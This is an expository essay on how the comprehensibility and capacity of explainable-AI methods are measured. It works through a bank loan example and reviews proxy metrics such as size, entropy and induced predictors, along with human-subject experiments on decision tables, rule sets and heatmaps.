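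The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects to this account, arguing that such abilities are a consequence of interpretability and not what it consists in. Someone might understand a model well but lack the words to explain it. People can also seem to have an ability without understanding anything, by repeating a memorised explanation or guessing correctly. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful working concept, not a definition. They also deny that parroting is explaining or that lucky guessing is predicting, and think evaluators can expose both by asking people to rephrase an explanation and to make predictions about a range of altered cases. They reject self-reports of understanding because these cannot distinguish a feeling of understanding from the corresponding ability.

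Krishnan also suggests pursuing fairness, accountability and similar aims directly instead of worrying about understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that these aims often have the same requirements, and that nobody can say how an explanation is supposed to make a system fairer without first saying what the explanation should enable someone to do.

Sokol and Flach are less willing to infer understanding from performance. They note that a person can replicate a process without understanding it, just as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answers. They propose a dialogue in which a machine examines the reader on what it has explained. The two positions are close in practice, since a varied set of prediction questions is already a simple form of examination. But a simulation test covers only one of the six abilities, so a good score on it should not count as proof of the other five.

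### Two formulas

Let *C*(*e*, *r*) be how well reader *r* grasps explanation *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (2025) lists six dimensions that can affect it: perceptual quality, memory cost, pattern decodability, cohesion, logical consistency and semantic fit.

Now let *E* be an explanation method and *E*(*x*) the explanation it gives for decision *x*. Write *K*(*r*) for how well the reader understands the model beforehand and *K*(*r*, *e*) for how well the reader understands it after seeing explanation *e*. The capacity of the method is the average gain:

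Capacity(*E*) = average over decisions *x* and readers *r* of [*K*(*r*, *E*(*x*)) − *K*(*r*)]

The first formula doesn't include the reader's understanding of the model. It also describes a level, whereas capacity is a gain. A loan officer who knows the bank's rule by heart will understand every letter immediately but learn nothing from it. Because capacity is an average, a method that improves experts' understanding and worsens beginners' by the same amount would score zero, which is a good reason to report the groups separately.

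Some definitions combine understanding the explanation with understanding the system. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) cites one that defines perceived understandability as the user's own judgement of how well they grasp an explanation and how it contributes to their understanding of the system. An applicant who found the bank's letter clear but learned little about the bank's system would not know how to rate the letter's understandability.

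### Scoring the loan example

We can calculate gains for the bank with a small simulation test. The test covers incomes of $20,000, $35,000, $45,000 and $60,000, each with low debt (under $10,000) and with high debt. One person has no explanation and says "refused" every time. A second has read the sentence about $5,000 and infers that everyone needs $50,000. A third has read and understood the full rule.

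| Income | Debt | Bank's decision | Always "refused" | Flat $50,000 threshold | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Low | Refused | Right | Right | Right |
| $20,000 | High | Refused | Right | Right | Right |
| $35,000 | Low | Approved | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| $35,000 | High | Refused | Right | Right | Right |
| $45,000 | Low | Approved | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| $45,000 | High | Refused | Right | Right | Right |
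| $60,000 | Low | Approved | Wrong | Right | Right |
| $60,000 | High | Approved | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Score** | | | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

If *K* is the share of correct predictions, the sentence raises it by 2/8 and the full rule by 4/8. Both readers may have understood their explanations perfectly, so *C* could be 1 in both cases.

The rule keeps its advantage only if people can follow it. Suppose half its readers understand it and score 8, while the other half give up and keep answering "refused". The average gain then falls to 2/8, the same as for the sentence. If more than half gave up, the sentence would be the better choice, even for someone who cares only about how well people understand the model.

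The choice of test cases also matters. Someone who always answers "refused" gets three of the four applicants with high debt right, and either explanation raises this to four. An evaluator who tested only those applicants would conclude that the sentence and the rule were equally good.

### Whether capacity is just comprehensibility plus fidelity

Evaluators probably can't leave out capacity and measure only comprehensibility and fidelity separately, because people may grasp an accurate explanation without understanding the model.

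If fidelity means only soundness, the sentence about $5,000 is a counterexample, because it is true and easy to grasp but brings half the gain of the full rule. A defender of the idea can also require completeness, which the sentence lacks. This works in the limiting case, because a reader who fully grasps a sound and complete account of how the model decides knows how the model decides.

It fails short of the limit. Suppose the bank tells one reader that an applicant with $20,000 and low debt was refused, and another that an applicant with $60,000 and high debt was approved. Each statement is true, easy to understand and about a single case. If both readers would have predicted "refused", the first gains nothing. The second corrects one mistake, and if that reader also assumes that having less debt never hurts an application, they correct another, for a gain of 2/8. The difference comes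 from what each reader already believed and could infer, which neither *C* nor fidelity measures.

Gains from separate explanations do not simply add up either. Suppose the refused applicant assumes that more income and less debt never hurt, and answers "refused" whenever in doubt. The applicant would get 6 of 8 cases right with either the sentence about $5,000 or the alternative counterfactual that reducing the debt to just under $10,000 would have meant approval. With both, the applicant would get 7 right, and would still be wrong only about the person with an income of $35,000 and low debt.

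*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) distinguishes whether a model is explainable from how much of it someone has explained. It measures the amount explained by the share of the model's parts that have an explanation and the share of the necessary combinations of parts that have one. An applicant who learned that the bank uses thresholds of $30,000 and $50,000, but not which applies to whom, would know the parts but not how they fit together.

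### From one explanation to the whole model

Zhou and colleagues mainly argue that people must understand local explanations before they can use them to understand a model. This is plausible, but their own example shows that understanding the explanations is far from enough to understand the model.

Zhou and colleagues examined a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 and the word "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". They turned the first part of this conclusion into a precise rule that words more positive than "memorable" have scores between 0.48 and 1. They then computed three quantities.

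- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. It was 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores really lie in the stated range. It was 3.1%.
- Sharpness is high when few words in general have scores in that range. It was 99.8%.

A reader could understand the score for "memorable" perfectly and still draw a conclusion from it that is wrong 97% of the time. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raised validity to 90.4% but cut sharpness to 28.6%, so the rule was usually right because it ruled out very little. Over a third of words like "for" had scores outside a narrow band around zero, so they were not negligible either.

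Zhou and colleagues also spent about three hours building a set of nine rules for the same model. Together the rules covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of words in new sentences. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the random baseline was around 75%.

Even a perfect set of such rules would not guarantee an understanding of the model. Validity measures how well someone can anticipate SHAP's scores, and if SHAP misdescribed the model, a person could predict every score and still be wrong about the model. ExSum is best seen as measuring how well people understand a method's explanations in general, a third thing between *C* and capacity. Understanding local explanations is also not always necessary, since the bank's employees can skip them and read the rule.

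Páez also argues that local explanations show which inputs mattered to a decision but not why those inputs mattered, because they leave out how the inputs depend on one another. He prefers readable surrogates of the whole model, such as small decision trees, in which people can see where alternative branches lead.

### Rating a method by the improvement it brings

The most formal version of the case for the method comes from Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*. They rate a procedure by how much it helps a "target model", which can be a person or a simple program, to do some task. Let *e*(*T*) be the target's expected error before it receives any information and *e*(*T*′) its error afterwards. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

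*e*(*T*′) ≤ δ · *e*(*T*).

The lower the δ a procedure can achieve, the better. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student. A parent can judge the teacher by testing the student before and after the lesson. If the student does worse after the lesson, δ is above 1, and the teacher was "interpretable but bad".

The workshop version of the paper, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), describes a case with a human student. The researchers showed a semiconductor engineer a list of at most four rules learned from production data. The engineer traced a problem to some gas flows and fixed it. The share of usable wafers rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95. Dhurandhar and colleagues insist on such an improvement because, they argue, anything could otherwise pass as an explanation of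 anything else.

The two versions call different things interpretable. When the information comes from a complex model, the workshop paper calls the model δ-interpretable if some procedure conveys useful information from it, whereas *TIP* applies the term to the procedure. Under the older wording, one good method makes a model interpretable even if the others are bad. A buyer comparing methods needs the newer wording because it applies to the methods themselves.

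If the task is to predict the bank's decisions, the error starts at 4/8. The sentence about $5,000 reduces it to 2/8, which gives δ = 0.5, and the full rule reduces it to zero, which gives δ = 0. Because δ is a ratio, it is 0 whenever the error falls to zero, however large the error was at the start. A reader who went from one mistake to none would also have a δ of 0, although the error would have fallen by only 1/8.

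The definition also accounts for the reader's limits. The target must remain the same kind of model after the lesson, so a linear model may adjust its weights but can't start using combinations of inputs. An applicant who could only think in terms of a single income threshold could score at most 6 on the eight cases, whatever the threshold, so no method could bring δ below 0.5.

But δ-interpretability measures error on the task at hand, which need not be predicting the model, so it does not quite measure a method's capacity. The engineer's task was to make better wafers, and the task at the bank might be to predict which applicants will repay. If people with low debts and incomes of $35,000 often default, someone who learned the bank's rule and trusted it could predict the bank's decisions perfectly but become worse at predicting repayment. A δ above 1 would then reflect the quality of the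 bank's model, even though the person had learned the rule from the explanation. To use δ as a measure of capacity, evaluators have to make predicting the model the task.

### Explanations that are partly false

Capacity and fidelity can also conflict. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that explanations of complex models "must be wrong". She reasons that if a simple explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Some critics conclude that surrogates and methods like LIME offer only an illusion of understanding.

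Defenders of these methods reply that science relies on models known to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. Students still learn something from it about why pressure rises with temperature, and the false assumption helps them by removing a complication that makes little difference under ordinary conditions. LIME's simpler model likewise treats minor influences as zero, which draws attention to the inputs that made a difference. Páez similarly says that surrogates only have to be "true enough" for the purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

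The loan example partly supports the defenders. A reader who believes the unsound statement "approval requires an income of $50,000" scores 6 of 8, two more than before and no worse than a reader of the true sentence about $5,000. If most people learned nothing from the full rule because it was too hard, the false statement would have the greater capacity.

The comparison with physics is also weaker because people who use the ideal gas law professionally know roughly when it stops working, whereas the bank's applicants cannot tell that the $50,000 figure does not apply to everyone. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends separate explanatory models for some purposes but warns that people may mistake a simplified account for the real mechanism. It also recommends checking the fidelity of these models, and using a readable model from the start where one can do the job.

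In the bank's case, adding "if you owe $10,000 or more" would make the statement true and only slightly less clear. Without those words, someone with an income of $35,000 and no debts might never apply for a loan that the bank would have approved.

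## Measures computed without human readers

Testing people takes time and money, and the results vary with who takes part, so many researchers use proxy measures. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures from the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups and recorded which of seven qualities each group addresses. Comprehensibility is not one of the seven, and the closest is parsimony, which requires explanations to be concise. Plausibility, or agreement with what people expect, also concerns readers, while the other five, including fidelity and computational efficiency, are technical.

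### Size, sparsity and file size

Five of the 41 groups address parsimony. The most popular of them, with 51 publications, measures size. An evaluator might count the rules in a rule set, the words in a sentence or the inputs that a counterfactual changes. For a feature attribution, the evaluator can count the inputs with nonzero scores, and an attribution with few of these is *sparse*. For a heatmap, the evaluator can save the image as a compressed file and measure the file size. A heatmap with one plain red patch makes a smaller file than one speckled with red.

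By these counts, the bank's sentence about $5,000 has a size of 1, because it changes only income, and the two-part rule has a size of 2. The attribution for the refused applicant also has a size of 2, with −½ for income and −½ for debt. If the reference case is instead the other applicant, who also owed $12,000, the size drops to 1, although the model, method, decision and reader are the same.

Four of the five parsimony groups, including size, belong to a class of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues describe as fully independent of the model. If the bank replaced its model but kept sending the old letters, their size would not change. Size is therefore at most evidence of how comprehensible the explanation is, and only if people find smaller explanations easier to understand, which takes an experiment to establish. It cannot show whether anyone has learned how the model behaves.

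Dembinsky and colleagues add that few measures have a threshold for a good score, so a size of 7 means little unless it is compared with the size of another explanation. They also warn about methods that directly optimize a measure. Many counterfactual methods, for example, search for the smallest change that reverses a decision, so an evaluator learns little by scoring them on how small the change is. They regard automatic scores for parsimony as useful proxies, but not as a replacement for finding out whether people can use an explanation.

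### Entropy

A count treats an input with a score of 0.01 like one with a score of 0.9. *Entropy*, a quantity from information theory, takes the distribution of the scores into account. The evaluator drops the minus signs, divides each score by the total so that the shares *p* add up to 1, and calculates

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Suppose an attribution gives three inputs shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy terms, −p log₂ p, are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.16 bits. Three equal shares give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three inputs. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of inputs, about 2.2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Evaluators who use entropy as a measure of complexity prefer the lower figure because a reader can concentrate on one main reason. But the attribution with the highest entropy is also easy to understand,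 since it can be described as "all three inputs mattered equally."

An evaluator can apply the same calculation to language models, where the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score each token's importance to the model's output. In a fact-checking example, the most important tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and an explanation that concentrated on these three would have low entropy. However, scores for single tokens cannot show that the model connected "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. Scores for pairs of tokens can, but a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs. An evaluator who selected explanations for low entropy or small size would therefore tend to reject pair scores, even though they are more informative.

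### A formula with a place for the reader

Size and entropy are the same for every reader, but the S-shaped function in *Interpretability is not Explainability* also depends on the complexity that the user can tolerate, *ω*ᵦ. To calculate the complexity *ω* of an if–then rule with *n* conditions on *s* different inputs, the paper proposes

*ω* = (*n*/*s*)(*n* − 1).

A rule with a single condition has a complexity of zero, and several conditions on the same input add more complexity than conditions on different inputs. Each half of the bank's rule has two conditions, one on debt and one on income, so each has a complexity of 1. For a set of rules, the paper allows either the sum or the average of the individual complexities, and its examples use the average. A forty-part rule with two such conditions in each part would have an average complexity of 1, the same as the bank's two-part rule,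 although the sums would be 40 and 2.

The paper offers two candidates for the function itself. The first is

*U* = exp(−(*ω*/3*ω*ᵦ)²),

and the second, based on the hyperbolic tangent, gives similar values near the user's limit. Both fall more gently than the curve used earlier for illustration. With the sum of 2 for the bank's rule, an applicant who tolerates a complexity of 1 gets a *U* of 0.64, and a loan officer who tolerates 4 gets 0.97.

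These tolerances are invented. The paper plots its results over a range of values for *ω*ᵦ and leaves the study of how people handle complexity to later work. The formula includes the reader's tolerance, but nobody has yet measured it. Measuring it would require testing people on explanations of known complexity, and those tests would already show how well those people understood the explanations. The formula would therefore save work only if the tolerances carried over to new explanations.

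The paper's method for combining several explanations is less convincing. If two explanations have scores of *a* and *b*, the combined score is *a* + *b* − *ab*, so adding an explanation can never lower the total, however much the user has to read. The paper suggests limiting the number of explanations in future. In its main example, a system that recommends educational resources, it combines *U* for a set of rules with a score of 0.81 for a SHAP explanation. The 0.81 reflects how accurate the system remains when it uses only the inputs that SHAP ranks highest, and does not depend on the user's tolerance. The total would therefore be 0.81 even for a user who understood none of the rules.

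### A language model as the grader

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, to apply the five-level comprehensibility rubric to 4,608 explanations. Four AI models had written these explanations, in four formats, to describe how they classified images. For each one, the grader received the image, the possible labels, the predicted label, the explanation and the rubric, and scored comprehensibility and eight other qualities from 1 to 5.

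| Format | Average comprehensibility |
|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.95 |
| List of visual features | 4.99 |
| If–then rules | 4.92 |
| Axioms in a formal logic | 3.97 |

The grader gave formal logic clearly lower scores than the other three formats, but those three scored so close to the maximum that their scores are little help in choosing between them.

Three researchers then scored a sample of 192 explanations with the same rubric, with two researchers scoring each explanation. The language model's comprehensibility scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the researchers' scores and differed from them by 0.28 points on average. This is good evidence that the language model grades much as a researcher would. It is weaker evidence about end users, because the rubric calls for explanations to be accessible to them but none took part. Neither the language model nor the researchers had to answer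 questions about the content of an explanation, so the scores are judgements of how easy the text looks to understand.

The rubric study also tested whether a grader needs to see the labelled example images that the classifying models used. A second language model graded the explanations with and without the images, and its two sets of comprehensibility scores had a correlation of 0.83, the highest for any of the nine qualities. The study attributes this to the fact that a grader can assess comprehensibility from the text alone. That makes comprehensibility a property of the explanation, and it means the grade does not measure whether the text describes the model correctly. Qwen3 VL 8B, one of the four models, wrote axioms that averaged 1.06 for covering the relevant content of the image, barely above the minimum, but 3.39 for comprehensibility and a perfect 5.00 for conciseness.

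### Easy to understand but uninformative

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, describe an extreme case of this problem. They explain an image classifier by training a second network to turn the activity in one of the classifier's layers back into a picture. Details that the classifier has discarded come out blurred or disappear. They measure comprehensibility by how close this picture is to the original image, assuming that people find real images more familiar than a network's internal concepts. The original image therefore scores highest, although, as they point out, it is easy to understand but reveals nothing about the model. Similarly, the bank could write to the refused applicant, "Your income is $45,000 and your debts are $12,000," which is clear but doesn't explain the refusal.

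They therefore also measure fidelity, by training a new classifier on the explanations and checking its accuracy. A setting called *α* controls the weight given to the classifier's behaviour relative to likeness to the original. In one set of runs, a small loss of comprehensibility brought nearly all of the available gain in fidelity. Raising *α* from 0 to 0.9 increased the distance from the original only from 7.49 to 8.35, while the new classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.1%. At *α* = 1 the accuracy was 90.3%, but the distance was 285.5 and the pictures were unrecognisable.

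Closeness to the input is a questionable measure even of comprehensibility. In one of Schneider and Vlachos's examples, the classifier mistakes a handwritten 9 for a 7, and the picture from its last layer shows a 7. The picture is easy to read and makes the error clear, but it counts as less comprehensible because it differs from the 9. They also applied their method to an untrained classifier with random weights. Its explanations were closer to the original images than those of the fully trained classifier, with a distance of 5.4 compared with 6.1.

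### Predictors built from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, judge explanations by their information instead of their form. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to reconstruct the model's outputs from it. In an automatic version of a simulation test, they turn each method's explanations into a simple predictor and compare its outputs with the model's on data not used to produce the explanations.

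Partial dependence plots, one of the four methods they tested, show how the construction works. Each input has its own curve. A program finds the height of the income curve at $35,000 by setting everyone's income to $35,000, leaving their debts unchanged and averaging the model's outputs. It predicts a new case by reading each curve at that person's values and adding each reading's difference from the overall average to that average.

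For example, if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average of the bank's eight test cases is 0.5. The income curve has the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the debt curve has 0.75 for low debt and 0.25 for high debt. For an income of $35,000 and low debt, the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75.

| Income | Low debt: prediction | Low debt: bank | High debt: prediction | High debt: bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
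| $20,000 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $35,000 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $45,000 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $60,000 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The score is *R*², which is 1 minus the predictor's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect copy of the model scores 1, and a predictor no better than guessing the average scores 0. Here every prediction is off by 0.25, and *R*² is 0.75. The score falls short of 1 because debt matters only for people with middling incomes, and separate curves for income and debt cannot express that. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if a model's inputs are statistically independent, as they are in this table, no other sum of separate curves can score higher.

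Two of the other methods, SHAP and LIME, produce scores for individual cases. Selbæk and Hammer average these scores over cases with similar input values to make curves, then add up the curves in the same way. The fourth method, accumulated local effects, draws curves like those of partial dependence but avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs. On 13 real datasets with four types of model, the average *R*² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's low score was partly due to the scale of its curves, since it rose to 0.76 when the researchers let the program stretch or shrink each curve. All four methods scored below zero when the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, which confirms that the measure depends on the content of the explanations.

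They also compared their measure with five older ones by using each to rank the four methods on the same model and data. The new measure had a rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, an established measure of fidelity, but only 0.00 with entropy and 0.01 with sparseness, which measures how unequal an explanation's scores are. Entropy and sparseness therefore measure something other than how much an explanation reveals about the model.

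In a further test, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling values, and counted how often each measure scored the intact version better. Their own measure did so 97% of the time and faithfulness correlation 98%, but sparseness did so only 35% of the time and entropy 32%, well below the 50% expected from chance. Noise tends to exaggerate the influence of some input, which concentrates the scores and makes the explanation look simpler. Selbæk and Hammer caution that the measures might have ranked differently if the scores had been damaged before being turned into curves. The result means that a good entropy score shouldn't be taken as a sign of a good explanation. Entropy could still be a measure of comprehensibility, because a false explanation can be easier to read than a true one.

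Selbæk and Hammer say that their measure shows whether explanations are informative, and that only tests with people can establish whether they are understandable. A method that spread its information over forty inputs could score well and still be useless in practice. In the bank's case, rounding each prediction in the table to the nearest decision gives all eight decisions correctly, but an applicant with the two curves on paper might never think of adding them up. The bank's full rule would score a perfect 1, and so would a rule with forty parts.

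Of the measures discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring the method's capacity, because it tests predictions of the model's output on new cases. But it replaces the reader with a fixed calculation, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what people could learn. Some readers would get less from the curves than the program does. Others might notice from a set of SHAP scores that debt matters only at certain incomes, a pattern the program cannot use because it treats each input separately.

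### Averages over many explanations

Most of these measures start from a single explanation, but people choosing between methods want a score for each method. Dembinsky and colleagues note that evaluators can combine the scores for individual explanations into an overall result. Evaluators usually take the average, which is a property of the method because it describes what the method typically produces, but an average of sizes still measures only size. A method that sends every refused applicant a sentence about income has an average size of 1, and a method that prints the bank's full rule has an average size of 2. The first method gets the better score, although the full rule brings twice the gain on the eight test cases if readers understand it.

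The average also depends on the models and cases that go into it. In the rubric study, the average comprehensibility of axioms ranged from 3.39 to 4.30 depending on which AI model wrote them. In the comparison of induced predictors, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets but on none of the five artificial ones with independent inputs, so a different mixture of datasets could have reversed the overall ranking. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on a single model that the result dominated every average that included it. They disclose the exclusion and defend it as suitable for comparing methods on average, but a bank whose data resembled the missing dataset would need to know about the failure.

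An average also hides the difference between a method's easy and hard explanations. Using an induced predictor avoids this averaging by combining the explanations before scoring them, but the score then applies to the whole collection. For LIME, the collection contained explanations of 300 cases, while a loan applicant normally sees only one explanation.

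## Experiments on how quickly and accurately people use an explanation

Counting an explanation's rules or words measures only indirectly how hard it is to read. A more direct method is to give people the explanation, ask them questions they can answer from it, and record how long they take and how often they are right. Most of the experiments described here date from before 2020 and used rule sets, tables, trees or short programs that people could read without help.

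### Tables, trees and rules

The bank could print its lending rule as a paragraph, a branching diagram or a *decision table*, which gives an outcome for every combination of conditions:

| Income | Debt under $10,000 | Debt of $10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $30,000 to $49,999 | Approve | Refuse |
| $50,000 or more | Approve | Approve |

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had inexperienced users solve credit-scoring problems with formats like these and recorded their accuracy, response times and confidence in their answers. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

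*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment from 2016, in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared two ways of organising rules. In a *decision list*, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. The bank's list might begin "If income is at least $50,000, approve", then "Otherwise, if income is at least $30,000 and debt is under $10,000, approve." In a *decision set*, each rule can be read separately. People answered multiple-choice questions faster and more accurately with decision sets. When they had to describe in writing which cases belonged to a class, they were three times as accurate with decision sets and wrote shorter descriptions.

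The best format for an explanation may depend on the task. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) varied the structure of decision trees and measured how people performed on four types of task, including classifying a case, explaining a classification and discovering something in the data. For example, a loan officer classifying one applicant needs to follow only one branch of a tree, but an auditor looking for unfair treatment has to compare several branches.

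### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Two experiments by largely the same group of researchers, at Harvard and Google, examined which features of a decision set make it hard to use as an explanation, which comparing formats does not reveal. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 crowd workers, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900.

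The participants read rules that an AI system had supposedly learned about what individual aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one set of rules, one line said that an alien who was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and another recommended fruit and grains for windy weekends. In the first experiment, participants only checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues added two tasks, choosing a recommendation and deciding whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

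Both teams varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's recommendation, the number of new concepts such as "windy", and how often the same conditions recurred. They also varied whether a new concept had its own name and line or was defined in full wherever the rules needed it. The table gives the estimated number of seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly.

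| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

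New concepts slowed people down considerably in both experiments. Repetition made little difference, and its effect was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the first experiment but only 8 or 9 in the second. One new concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines in the second experiment, but only as much as one or two in the first. A proxy measure that counts lines gives a definition the same weight as any other line, and this ratio varied too much between the experiments to provide a fixed correction.

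Both teams had expected names for new concepts to save time, but the names slowed people down. In the bank example, this would mean defining "lightly indebted" in one line and using the phrase in another, instead of writing "debt under $10,000" in the rule itself. Narayanan and colleagues noted that having to look at a second line accounts for part of the delay, but thought the delay was too long for the extra lines alone to explain. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay.

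Accuracy changed much less than speed. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. They attribute this to having told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so that people took longer on hard questions instead of making mistakes. Under a strict time limit, people might have made more errors. In the medicine version of the earlier experiment, accuracy fell somewhat as the number of lines grew but rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues mention that some kinds of difficulty might make people think more carefully. If so, an explanation could become slower to read but better understood, and an evaluator would have to decide whether speed or correctness mattered more.

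Participants' ratings of ease mostly followed their response times. Lage and colleagues point out that crowd workers have another reason to like quick tasks, since finishing sooner raises their hourly pay, so this match is weaker support for using ratings in place of timing.

The results also come from a selected group of readers. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took several minutes over a single question. This left 452 of the 600 participants in the first experiment and only 367 of the 900 in the second. The researchers reasonably wanted to filter out people who were clicking through for the money, but they probably also removed some who tried and could not follow the rules. A bank would want to know about such readers, since some of its applicants will resemble them.

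Even among the remaining participants, the difficulty of an explanation depended on the question. In the second experiment, people took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to say whether changing a fact would alter the answer than to choose a recommendation, and they were less accurate. Reading time therefore depends on the explanation, the readers and the task, so a time of 30 seconds on one task may not hold for another.

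These times don't measure how well people understood an AI system, because the experiments didn't use one. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, to resemble what an AI system might learn, so that they could control the rules' complexity precisely. The design works well for that purpose, but it means that the rules alone determined which answers were correct.

In practice, the rules may misdescribe the model. Suppose the bank gives readers the false statement "approval requires an income of $50,000" and asks whether it is consistent with approving someone who has an income of $35,000 and no debts. The correct answer is no, and most readers would probably give it within seconds. The statement would score very well on comprehensibility, even though the bank does approve such people. In a simulation test based on the bank's real decisions, the same answer would be wrong. Lage and colleagues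 call one of their tasks "simulation", but their participants predicted what the rules implied, not what a separate model did.

### Changing only the presentation

If two versions of an explanation have the same content and come from the same method, any difference in how people handle them must come from the presentation. In an experiment with sets of rules, 338 crowd workers were much faster when the layout lined up the conditions on each input, and somewhat faster when the conditions appeared as small graphics instead of symbols. Neither change made them less accurate. This may partly explain the success of decision tables, which also line up the conditions.

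An evaluator who compares two explanation methods, only one of which uses an aligned layout, could easily mistake the effect of the layout for a difference between the methods. The evaluator can avoid this by showing both methods' output in the same layout, or each method's output in both layouts.

In March 2025, Labarta and colleagues ran an experiment on how heatmaps are presented. Each of their 455 crowd workers saw 16 images that an AI system had classified, together with heatmaps from one of three methods, GradCAM, LIME or LRP. Every participant saw the same three colour schemes. BWR and Coolwarm run from blue to red, and Cividis was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. For each image, participants decided whether the AI system had classified it correctly, then rated their confidence, the effort it took and how efficiently they could work.

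Participants' decisions were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. The published rates also imply that they gave one of the two possible answers almost as often when it was wrong (67%) as when it was right (70%), so their answers depended very little on whether the AI system was correct.

Labarta and colleagues report that the colour scheme did not significantly affect performance. This is weak evidence that colour doesn't matter, because participants were close to guessing with every scheme and had little room to do worse with any of them. The statistical tests listed in the paper also compare participants with and without visual impairments within each scheme, not the schemes with one another.

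Those comparisons did show that the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, felt less confident and less efficient than the other 377 and found the task more effortful. The size of each gap is measured by *r*, which is 0 if neither group has an advantage and 1 if every unimpaired participant gives a better rating than every impaired one. An *r* of 0.3 means that an unimpaired participant picked at random has about a 65% chance of giving a better rating than an impaired one. For efficiency, the gap was 0.25 with BWR, 0.52 with Cividis and 0.69 with Coolwarm. The gap was therefore wider with Cividis, the scheme designed for colour-blind people, than with BWR.

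Labarta and colleagues regard these results as support for their theory that legibility affects understanding. The results do suggest that some readers need more effort to use heatmaps than others do. But nobody asked the participants what the colours meant or which part of an image had mattered most, so the experiment cannot show whether any scheme helped people read the heatmaps correctly. The question they did answer is a poor substitute, because someone may see that a heatmap highlights a fish and still not know whether the AI system named the right species.

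### When the explanation is the model

Readable models are a special case, because an explanation can reproduce the whole model. Muggleton and colleagues worked with such models and proposed a definition of comprehensibility that an experimenter can apply directly. They took the idea from reading tests for schoolchildren, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program *P* for a population *S* is

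*C*(*S*, *P*) is the average accuracy with which people from *S* use *P* to classify new, randomly drawn cases, after studying *P* briefly and without seeing it again.

*Inspection time* is a separate quantity that measures how long people study the program before they apply it. The definition requires new cases, so people can't succeed by memorising the examples they have seen.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* adapts this definition to compare two models by the mistakes people make with them, but leaves out the requirement that people work from memory. It also distinguishes comprehensibility from *justifiability*, or agreement with what the user already knows, and from *plausibility*, or how likely the user is to accept the model. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible because it is easy to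 apply, even though it contradicts what people know about the weather. A bank's model that refuses every applicant would be perfectly comprehensible for the same reason.

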